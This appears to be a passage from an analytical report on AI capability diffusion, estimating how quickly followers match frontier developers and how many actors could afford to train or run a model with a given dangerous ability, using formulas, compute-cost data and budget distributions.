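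Specialised models may be an exception to the leaders' advantage. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and similar tools could matter for biological weapons. A small laboratory could be the first to build a dangerous model of that kind.

The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and that actors can use only models they trained themselves. In practice, the largest companies have raised their spending much faster than others and keep more of their methods secret, which widens their lead. Open-weight releases and paid access narrow it by letting other actors use models they did not train.

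### How long a follower needs

Suppose a leader spends R times as much as a follower on its final training run. Both increase their spending by a factor s each year, and a dollar of training becomes g times as effective each year for both. If the follower spends one unit today, matching the leader's current model would take R units. After t years the follower spends s^t units, and each does the work of g^t of today's. The follower therefore reaches the leader's old level when (g × s)^t = R, which gives

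**t = ln R ÷ ln(g × s)**

With R = 10, s = 3 and g = 3, the delay is 2.30 ÷ 2.20, or about 1.05 years. With g = 10, it is about 8 months. The factor g combines improvements in chips and software. If chip price-performance grows by half each year, software efficiency must double annually to reach g = 3 and grow nearly sevenfold annually to reach g = 10.

A threefold rise in spending is realistic for leaders. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, faster than the 2.4-fold rate since 2016. At g = 3, these rates give delays of about 12 and 14 months respectively, so the choice between them matters little. Small actors may not be able to raise their budgets at all, so the table also gives the delay for a follower whose spending stays flat.

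| Follower's budget when the leader reaches the level | Budget triples yearly, g = 3 | Budget triples yearly, g = 10 | Flat budget, g = 3 | Flat budget, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the leader's | 1.05 years | 8 months | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| One hundredth | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| One thousandth | 3.1 years | 2 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of R, each tenfold increase in the leader's spending adds the same amount of time to its lead. The logarithm also limits the effect of errors in the data. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares GPT-4.5, at $340 million and 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, with DeepSeek-V3, at $5.4 million and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which gives an R of 63 in dollars. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's compute about ten times higher. If the true R were also ten times larger, the delay would grow by a year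 at g = 3, or by 8 months at g = 10.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes the 63-fold difference to DeepSeek's more economical design, but part of it probably reflects OpenAI's choice to train a much larger model. The formula needs to separate these two causes because it assumes equal software, with R measuring only spending. If the leader also has secret methods that let it use a fifth of the compute, a spending ratio of 10 has the same effect as a ratio of 50, and the delay at g = s = 3 rises from 1.05 to 1.8 years. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers of smaller models use compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others, although the biggest spenders are not always the most efficient.

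The other assumption is that the follower does not distil the leader's model. Distillation shortens the delay by making the follower's dollars more effective but not the leader's. Epoch AI's compute estimates give an R of about 11 for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. With g = 10 and s = 3, the formula predicts a delay of eight to nine months, close to the 8.4 months before an open-weight model outscored GPT-5. The match is partly luck, because the follower's software and its use of other models' outputs are unknown.

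### The argument that small budgets converge

If the leader's spending grows faster than the follower's, the follower's delay in matching the leader lengthens every year. Even so, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that models trained on small budgets will end up nearly as good as the best ones, because returns to compute diminish.

They measure quality by loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the word that actually comes next. They use a scaling law for the loss of a well-designed model trained with C FLOP:

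**L(C) = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7**

More compute cannot reduce a language model's loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Halving the loss above 1.7 takes roughly 90 times more compute.

Gundlach and colleagues then compare a leader with a developer that never spends more than $1,000. Both start at $1,000, which buys 10^20 FLOP. Each year, better chips multiply the FLOP per dollar by 1.4, and better algorithms make each FLOP worth 2.8 times as much. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's grows 14-fold. With these rates, the scaling law gives the following losses above the floor.

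| Years since the start | Leader's spending | Small developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The difference peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader is spending hundreds of thousands of times as much by year ten. Gundlach and colleagues date the start to 2017, when $1,000 could still pay for a leading model, so the peak would have come around 2020. Under an older scaling law with a smaller exponent, the peak comes about ten years after the start. The result hardly changes if the leader's spending stops growing after five years, which matters because a $200 billion training run is not certain to happen.

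The gap between the small developer and the leader narrows when measured in loss but widens when measured in years. In year ten, the small developer reaches the loss the leader had in year five, a delay of five years. It will not match the leader's year-ten model until year 19, a delay of nine years.

The evidence for convergence is better for people who use models than for those who train them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, between the best model overall and the best one costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens shrank quickly. They attribute this to the price of running a model, which they estimate falls at least ninefold a year. When the price falls tenfold, a user can run a model ten times larger for the same money, and training a model of that size well takes about 100 times the compute. They also compared models by training budget,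 using the number of parameters because they had no compute data. That comparison was inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or growing.

Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts human writing better. For a 5% error rate, the observer needs 2.65 divided by the difference in loss, or 13 tokens when the difference peaks and 30 in year ten. The researchers take the increase as a sign that the models are becoming indistinguishable. Thirty tokens is still only a sentence or two, although a human would need far more text than an ideal observer.

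### Why a small difference in loss can matter

To complete a long task, a model must get many steps right in a row. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, approximates the probability that a model gets a task of T tokens right as e^(−L × T), where L is the model's loss above the floor. In year ten of the table above, the small developer's model gets a single token right 90% of the time and the leader's 99%. Over 10 tokens the figures are 36% and 87%, and over 50 tokens, 0.6% and 49%. The approximation assumes that errors are independent and that any error fails the task, so it underestimates models that notice and correct their mistakes. It still shows how a loss difference of 0.09 can determine whether a model works on longer tasks.

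A model's average loss may also barely reflect an important skill. Very few tokens in a large collection of text depend on elementary arithmetic, so learning arithmetic hardly lowers the average. Gundlach and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They also doubt that their argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which teach a model things it would not learn by imitating human text. This is a serious limit because much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning.

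Fogelson and colleagues prove more generally that the leader and the fixed-budget developer always converge eventually on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score. On a measure with no upper limit, they converge only if it grows extremely slowly with compute C, more slowly than log log C. In chess, for example, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a bigger computer adds nothing to the win rate against humans, but stronger programs still beat weaker ones.

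METR's time horizon has no upper limit. For illustration, Fogelson and colleagues assume that the leader's horizon doubles every seven months, and that a developer on a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed, with both starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. Their constants give these values for two later dates:

| Start of | Leader's 50% time horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Leader's success on 4-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on 4-hour tasks |
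|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 320 hours | 8 hours | 98% | 65% |
| 2035 | 121,000 hours | 220 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

The gap in time horizon grows from about 300 hours to more than 120,000, while the gap in success on four-hour tasks falls from 32 percentage points to 3. Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates. METR has since measured a shorter doubling time, which would widen the gap in hours.

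Pilz and colleagues had already allowed for convergence in fields with a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer brings any useful improvement. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep an advantage where the goal is to beat an opponent, as in financial trading or a lawsuit. They disagree with Gundlach and colleagues mostly about how many valuable tasks have a ceiling, which nobody has measured.

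### What strengthens the leaders

Continued spending is the most reliable way to stay ahead. Mertens and colleagues compared the top model at the start of their data, Llama 2 70B, with the top model at the end, GPT-4.5. The score, corrected for guessing, rose from 30% to 85%, while training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold. They estimate that the extra compute alone would have raised the score by more than the observed gain. But Fogelson and colleagues note that spending can keep growing exponentially only if revenue does, and *Sovereign by necessity?* projects that single training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If the leader's budget stopped growing while a follower's budget, a tenth the size, kept tripling each year, the two would be equal in about two years.

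Some methods help only in large training runs, which acts like extra growth in the leader's spending.

A leader can also gain an advantage by spending more compute when the model is used. Gundlach and colleagues make the simple assumption that ten times as much compute per answer makes up for a tenth as much training compute, and vice versa. A leader with a tenfold advantage in both then has an effective R of 100. At g = s = 3, that doubles the delay to 2.1 years if the follower increases both budgets at the same pace. The advantage probably has limits. Fogelson and colleagues report that in some board games a program's playing strength levels off as it gets more time to think, and that longer computation has brought sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizon. But a rich actor can also use the compute to run more copies, and Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much that helps.

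AI may also speed up its maker's own research. Pilz and colleagues suggest, only in a footnote, that leaders could use capable models as automated workers to improve chips and algorithms. If the leader keeps the gains secret, the formula gives a much longer delay. Suppose both leader and follower triple their spending each year, while the leader's dollars become ten times as effective annually and the follower's five times. An R that starts at 10 reaches an effective 80 after three years, and the delay grows from 10 months to 19. The advantage is smaller if the discoveries leak or if followers can buy access to the same models for their own research.

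### A lasting lead does not keep a dangerous ability rare

Many actors can reach a fixed dangerous level of capability even if the leader stays ahead. In the formula, a follower that the leader always outspends tenfold still passes any given level about a year after the leader. An actor with a thousandth of the leader's budget, and no prospect of increasing it, passes that level after three to six years. By then the leader has more than a thousand times as much effective compute, but that does not stop the small actor from using the capabilities it has.

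The time-horizon example leads to the same conclusion even though it favours the leader. In 2030 the model of a developer on a fixed budget cannot reliably carry out an attack needing 200 hours of skilled human work. In 2035 the developer's model succeeds at such tasks about half the time, although the leader's model handles tasks more than 500 times longer.

The cost of training a frontier model can rise while the cost of matching older models falls. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which a frontier training run goes from $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030. Over the same period, the cost of matching the previous frontier by adapting open-weight models falls from tens of millions of dollars to about $5 million. The ratio between the two costs grows from 40 to several thousand.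 These projections depend on developers continuing to release strong open-weight models.

Some harms depend mainly on whether a model crosses a capability threshold. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reproducing a known software flaw, automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Once a model does these reliably, a better one adds comparatively little. Other harms keep growing with capability, as attackers become able to hit more targets at once or adapt faster to active defenders. The leader's advantage still matters for these harms because defenders may have it too.

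Critical attempts also depend on crossing the threshold, so a developer in tenth place that crosses it adds as much to the total as the one in first. Jayson Lynch, a co-author of *Meek Models*, told MIT Sloan that "lots of people will have access to really strong models" in the not-too-distant future. The argument does not need a forecast that pessimistic about the leaders, because dangerous abilities would spread even if the largest models stayed far ahead.

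### When a lead helps defence

A leader can use its better model to protect others before weaker models with the same dangerous ability become common. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when large developers are well ahead a "governance window", during which trusted organisations can design safety procedures. They suggest that a careful organisation could lengthen it by investing much more. By the formula, outspending everyone by another factor of ten adds only 8 months to a year if followers' budgets triple annually. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that the window lets small groups accumulate power.

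According to Pilz and colleagues, a lead may help less in biology than in cybersecurity, because even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

The leader's lead is largest against individuals and much smaller against a state that can train nearly as good a model. It shrinks towards zero as performance approaches a ceiling, but the leader can still run many more copies of its model than an attacker can. This helps defenders with tasks they can divide among the copies, such as scanning software or monitoring networks.

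Pilz and colleagues point out that a defensive system may also need access to private networks and authority to act without waiting for a person, which creates new risks. Protecting people from AI-driven manipulation might require reading their messages. Companies may have no commercial reason to build such defences, so governments might have to pay for them.

This assumes that the leader can control its own model. If it cannot, deploying the model as a defence could cause the disaster. A leader that slows down to solve this problem loses some of its lead.

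## Obstacles other than compute

A developer that can pay for a training run may still be unable to carry it out, which the formula for a follower's delay ignores. Meta had plenty of chips when it published Llama 3.1 405B, then the best open-weight model available, in July 2024. But Llama 4, released in April 2025, trailed the leading models, and Meta held back the largest version it had announced. Meta then hired Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI, to lead its AI work, and recruited researchers from competitors. Muse Spark, its first model under Wang, came out a year later, about two months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index.

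DeepSeek did better with less money, coming close to OpenAI's o1 within four months of its preview. But SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, so it was small only compared with the American leaders. The two cases suggest that once a developer has hardware on that scale, its staff, data and methods matter more than another billion dollars. The evidence is thin, because Meta was also adding chips while it recovered, so its new staff may deserve only part of the credit.

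### Experiments before the final run

Before the final training run, a developer has to find out which methods work. Training small trial models, generating synthetic data and testing ideas that fail all use chips.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute for research and development (R&D), using press reports of figures that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded another $1 billion for research compute whose cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion and total R&D compute at $5 billion. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, a tenth of that total. Most of the $500 million went to GPT-4.5, which Epoch thinks was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months.

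The figures included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and OpenAI has not explained how it separates training from research. But two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu (which also trades as Z.ai), published their R&D compute costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these costs with estimates of what the companies' released models had cost to train.

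| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | R&D spending per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu call that a lower bound because they could not remove the experiments behind Hailuo from the total. Zhipu's spending figure covers only compute bought from other companies, so its real total is probably higher.

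These ratios are well above the 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues estimated for development compute. Denain and Wu count everything a company spends on research, including work on later models and on models it never releases, while Cottier and colleagues looked at the development of individual models. Denain and Wu also measure dollars, and the ratio in FLOP would be smaller because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Applying the company-wide ratios to DeepSeek-V3 gives $25 million to $58 million of computing behind a final run that cost $5.6 million, compared with $7 million to $22 million using the older ratios.

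Spending on research compute is growing fast at the frontier. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in an S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, compared with at least $1.20 billion of $2.33 billion a year earlier. The filing does not separate final training runs from experiments.

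A follower should need fewer experiments, because it can see which ideas worked for others. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Zhipu does not, and a comparison of three companies is weak evidence either way. MiniMax and Zhipu built competitive models on 3% to 4% of OpenAI's R&D compute budget, but they still spent $141 million and $216 million, respectively, in a year. A newcomer that wants to keep producing strong models, and not just repeat one published recipe, should plan to spend similar amounts.

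### People, unwritten knowledge and secrecy

Engineers learn from experience which small-scale results will hold in a large run and what to change when training goes wrong halfway through. Published papers seldom contain this kind of knowledge, and a lack of it also slowed earlier weapons programmes. Mertens and colleagues attribute a factor of nearly 7 to company-specific techniques, which gives a rough measure of the knowledge's value. By that estimate, a developer that knows only the shared techniques could reach the same score with about seven times as much compute. Meta could have afforded the extra compute for Llama 4, so the model's results suggest that this substitution has limits.

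Newcomers must also outbid the leaders for staff. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic earned about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. Companies with that much income can match almost any salary offer. Meta's experience shows that a very rich company can still recover by hiring, but it took about a year.

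Secrecy makes it harder to acquire know-how without hiring people who have it. Even developers that release their model weights withhold important information about their training data. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases in its September 2026 survey, none of which came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can run these models but could not rebuild one exactly.

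### Data, expert labour and practice tasks

The missing recipes for training data matter because most of the know-how may be in the data. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2. If software efficiency improved tenfold a year, V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models' designs do not look very different. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho says he thinks better data accounts for most of the gain, although he is not convinced that the numbers fully add up.

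Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data and related costs, including simulated task environments for reinforcement learning. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, has had revenue of over $1 billion. Part of this money pays experts to write problems and judge answers in their own fields, work that a general collection of web pages cannot replace.

This obstacle shrinks for each kind of task as the task gets older. Followers can buy environments second-hand at a discount, and for programming they could always draw on the huge amount of public code on GitHub. But Lambert observes that followers have to change their methods constantly to keep up, because the leaders move on to tasks with little public data. Material on some dangerous skills, such as laboratory work with pathogens, is probably also hard to buy, but this offers less protection if general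 reasoning carries over to dangerous tasks, as Anthropic's distillation research suggests.

### Thousands of chips and the power to run them

When thousands of chips work in step, a single fault can stop all of them. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 H100s, roughly one every three hours. The team has to notice each failure, replace the faulty part and restart from a saved copy, losing as little work as possible.

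Engineering skill affects the price of every useful FLOP. Denain and Wu assume that the Chinese companies' chips reached 15% to 35% of peak speed in pre-training and 1% to 20% in reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning figures are lower because the model spends much of its time writing attempts, which uses the chips inefficiently. Published training programs have made small runs easy, as nanochat shows, but large-scale reinforcement learning is newer and less documented, so it still depends on a strong team.

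Electricity and building sites mostly limit the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The 6,750 H100s that could repeat GPT-4's training in 90 days draw 4.7 megawatts, or perhaps 10 with the rest of the servers and the cooling, which is a hundredth of that data centre's power. For GPT-4.5, the chips alone would draw 28 to 70 megawatts, based on Epoch's figures.

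Grid connections can delay projects that large. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Anthropic has promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and to bring new power generation online.

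Anthropic's position also shows that turning money into compute takes time. It has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Yet according to the filing, its customers consistently want more compute than it has. Anthropic links its current income to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance, and it pays more per unit when it needs extra at short notice. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives one total for its future orders, while Tom's Hardware adds up the named deals to about $800 billion, including options and estimates. A newcomer with cash in hand would have to wait behind orders like these.

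### The cost of running a finished model

An actor with a trained model still has to pay each time it uses the model. For the largest open-weight models, the hardware alone is an obstacle. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's report lists a configuration with 64 or more accelerators (AI chips). Mozilla concludes that most people who hold a copy of K3 cannot run it.

K3 can also run on smaller set-ups. The chipmaker AMD (2026) ran it on eight of its own accelerators, though it noted that it was not aiming for peak performance. The cloud company Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s at $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day and $560,000 a year. The chip counts differ because eight chips are enough to hold the model and answer a few requests, while 64 can serve many users quickly. At the $9.50 an hour that Nebius charged for a Blackwell B300 in October, 64 chips would cost $5.3 million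 a year. A small group could therefore afford to run K3 for a day or a week, but not as a permanent service.

The price of a fixed capability falls quickly, although estimates of the rate vary widely. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell 13-fold each year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives this decline as about 47% a quarter since 2023. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 answered 75% of the questions in GPQA Diamond correctly at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, 750 times less.

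The decline in that example is much faster than average, and declines seem to slow over time. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper summary of the research, reports that prices on the five benchmarks fell 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years. Those rates are equivalent to 75-fold and about fivefold declines a year.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by their price at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. It fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the top group of scores and 1.7-fold for the bottom group. Across all models, the fall was almost half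 as large as among the best-value ones.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reached a far lower figure. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices and estimated that the typical price per token for a model of constant capability fell about 40% (1.7-fold) a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell, though the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered few of the cheapest models.

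| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Lowest price per token for a given score | Three years to early 2025 | 9× to 900×, and 40× for GPT-4's level on science questions |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost per question for a given score | Since 2023 | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark on the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5× to 10× |
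| Zhu | Typical posted price per token at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× (1.1× to 2.4×) |

Much of the disagreement between the estimates comes from which buyer they describe. An actor that wants one particular ability can choose the cheapest model that has it, so estimates that follow the cheapest models describe that actor's costs better than Zhu's average of the whole market. Those estimates probably still overstate the price fall, because some cheap models got their scores through benchmark tuning. Zhu checked nine of the tests behind the capability scale, and six showed signs that questions had leaked into training data. Dropping those six roughly halved the estimated price fall under two of the three statistical treatments. Zhu's index also stopped falling between January and July 2026, while chip rents were climbing.

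Different estimates give very different forecasts. GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox cost roughly $1,000 each in October 2026. Three years later, the same result would cost under a dollar at Roodman and Bye's rate, $8 at the slower of Gundlach and colleagues' rates, and about $220 at Zhu's. Even a price of roughly $1,000 would not deter a criminal group with a valuable target.

Running the best models has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at its highest setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

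The philosopher Toby Ord argues that running costs will remain a burden because reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer answers well. Longer answers make each use cost more, whereas training is paid for once. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability soon falls and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether running costs hold back progress on long tasks by counting only the successes that cost less than a fixed fraction of a human's pay, from a quarter down to a thirty-second. Even the tight limits barely slowed the growth in the length of task that models can complete. High running costs therefore seem to delay wide use of a new ability by a year or two, but not prevent it.

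### Whether AI systems can replace the missing staff

If AI systems can write training code, run experiments and interpret the results, an actor without a team of experts might rent AI systems to do that work. There was some evidence for this in 2026, when AI agents contributed to the last improvements in nanochat's record and to four NanoGPT speedrun records. Those were small gains on a small, public program that lets an agent test an idea in minutes. In a verdict published on 9 October 2026, Epoch AI said that AI could not yet automate AI research but would claim that it could.

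Anthropic treats full automation of its research as a goal it has not yet reached. According to Mowshowitz, the company says in its filing that automating its research is the core of its business plan, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. The filing is also a sales document, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than of what its models can do.

Automated researchers would also need chips, both to run and to test each idea they propose by experiment. Ho describes a possible compute bottleneck, in which software cannot improve quickly unless developers also keep scaling up their training runs, but he calls the evidence shaky and thinks automated researchers might find ways around it. If the bottleneck is real, AI assistance replaces a shortage of people with a shortage of compute. This would help a state or large company with many chips and few experts far more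 than a small group that lacks both.

AI assistants help small groups most when the knowledge they need is already published. An assistant can explain or debug a published training program or set up a server, which used to take an experienced engineer. It helps less with the unpublished methods behind the factor of 7, which it could learn only from a company's private records or by repeating the experiments. For now, AI assistance probably lowers the skill needed to copy and adapt models much more than the skill needed to build a strong one from scratch.

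### Which obstacles hold against whom

The ratings in the table are judgements based on this evidence. The first four columns cover actors that want to train their own model to roughly the level of a recent frontier model. The last column covers the obstacles that remain for any of them after downloading open weights.

| Obstacle | Rich state | Large company | Small group | Individual | After downloading open weights |
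|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | Low | Moderate | High | Prohibitive | Almost none |
| Skilled people and know-how | Moderate to high | Moderate | High | Prohibitive | Some, for adapting the model |
| Data and practice tasks | Moderate | Moderate | High | Prohibitive | Only for skills the model lacks |
| Engineering of large clusters | Moderate | Moderate | High | Prohibitive | None |
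| Power and sites | Low | Low, but high at the frontier | Low if it can rent | Low if they can rent | None |
| Running the model | Low | Low | Moderate | High for the largest models | Unchanged |

AI researchers are the hardest thing for a rich state to get. It can find sites for data centers and buy chips, unless export controls cut off the supply, but the best researchers work for companies, often in another country. A state without a strong domestic AI company to turn to may need years to train or attract a team. Large companies can hire researchers, as Meta did, but they must justify the expense to shareholders.

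A small group might raise the $7.6 million needed to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run at October 2026 compute rental prices. But a company like Zhipu spends eight dollars on R&D compute for every dollar it spends on the final run, and the group would also lack the data recipe. An individual is even further from being able to train such a model. Most small actors will therefore gain a dangerous capability by adapting someone else's model or paying for access to one.

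An actor who downloads a model's weights benefits from the developer's experiments, data, staff and cluster, but still needs money to run the model and some skill to adapt it. An individual who cannot rent servers may also have to wait until a smaller model has the same ability.

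## Estimating how many actors can build a given system

Suppose training a system with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion today and five actors can pay for it. The number that could pay in two years depends on how fast the cost falls and how many actors have smaller budgets.

### The formula

Better chips and software divide the cost of reaching a capability level by g each year, where g is the same factor as in the formula for a follower's delay. A level that costs C₀ today costs C₀ ÷ g^t after t years.

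Budgets are very unequal. A handful of companies can put $1 billion into one final training run, and many more could find $10 million. The simplest description is a power law, in which the number of actors able to spend at least C is proportional to C^(−a). With a = 1, ten times as many actors can afford a run at a tenth of the price. With a = 0.5, only about three times as many can. If N₀ actors can afford the level today, the number after t years is

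**N(t) = N₀ × g^(a × t)**

If a = 1 and five actors can pay $1 billion for a system, then with g = 3 the price falls to $111 million after two years, and 45 actors can pay it. With g = 10, the price falls to $10 million and 500 actors can pay it. With g = 60, it falls to about $280,000 and 18,000 actors can pay it. Reaching g = 60 would take a 40-fold yearly gain in software, which is near the top of the published estimates.

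The estimate of 18,000 actors is unrealistic because the formula leaves out people, data and unpublished know-how, which would limit the number of actors first. If each actor needed a team of 50, together they would need 900,000 people who know how to train large models, and far fewer exist. Money and chips would not stop them, because when a = 1 the number of actors multiplied by the price is always $5 billion, so all 18,000 runs together would cost no more than the original five.

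A crude fix is to add a cost that does not depend on g. Suppose every actor also needs $20 million for staff and experiments, enough to pay 40 engineers $500,000 each. The counts after two years become 38, 167 and 247, so the spread between the slowest and fastest rates shrinks from 400-fold to less than sevenfold. The count cannot pass 250, however cheap compute becomes. The $20 million is only an illustration, but once g is large, the count depends more on this fixed cost than on g. AI systems that could do the engineers' work would lower the fixed cost.

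The formula also relies on the simplifications that Pilz and colleagues made for the access effect, including constant budgets. If every actor's budget grows s-fold a year, g × s replaces g. If budgets doubled every year, the figure of 45 would rise to 180.

### How unequal budgets are

The result depends almost as much on *a* as on *g*. The table starts with five actors able to build the system and shows how many can do so after two years, excluding the fixed cost.

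| Exponent a | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 50 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 126 | about 1,500 |
| 1 | 45 | 500 | 18,000 |
| 1.5 | 135 | 5,000 | about 1.1 million |

The usual argument for a = 1 rests on economists' finding that the number of American firms above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size. But a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue cannot spend much of it on training, while a start-up with no revenue may raise hundreds of millions from investors.

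Records of training compute are more direct evidence. Epoch AI identified 33 models from 12 developers that were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. It estimates that seven of those developers had a model above 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and that two, Anthropic and xAI, had one above 10^26. Epoch gave no figures for the newest models from OpenAI and Google, so the number of developers above 10^26 may be four. If the number of developers falls from 12 to between two and four when the compute threshold rises tenfold, a is between 0.5 and 0.8.

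A count of smaller models gives a similar estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, about ten times the number above 10^25. That implies an a of 0.5 over that hundredfold range of compute. The true value of a is probably higher, because many small models are missing from Epoch's database.

In its forecasts, Epoch also assumed how many notable models (highly cited, widely used, very expensive or otherwise important) would fall within a factor of ten of the year's largest run by 2030. It used 3, 11 and 56 in its conservative, median and aggressive scenarios. If the power law holds, these correspond to values of the exponent a of about 0.5, 1 and 1.7. The historical median is 3, so setting a = 1 means assuming that compute will be spread more evenly than it usually has been.

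The spread of training runs above 10^25 FLOP since GPT-4 in March 2023 provides a rough test of the formula. Better software does not help anyone reach a fixed number of FLOP, so only cheaper chips and bigger budgets count. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and budgets grow threefold, which together multiply the compute a developer can buy by 25 over the 27 months to the tally. Starting from one able developer, the formula predicts 25 developers with a = 1, ten with a = 0.7 and five with a = 0.5. The actual number was 12. If three companies could already have trained such a model in early 2023, which is quite possible, the best-fitting value of a drops to about 0.4.

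These data describe only actors that trained large models. Others could have but chose not to, so *a* may be closer to 1 for actors that are merely able to train them. For those that do train them, 0.7 is a reasonable working value, which reduces the worked example from 500 actors to 126 at *g* = 10.

### Models, developers and lineages

There are fewer actors than models because some companies have built several. OpenAI accounts for eight of Epoch's 33 models, Google for six and Anthropic for five. Epoch leaves out fine-tuned versions, such as the many variants of Llama 3.1 405B. But it lists o1 and o3 separately, although it thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. In its forecasts, Epoch uses a stricter rule, counting DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because they share a pre-training run.

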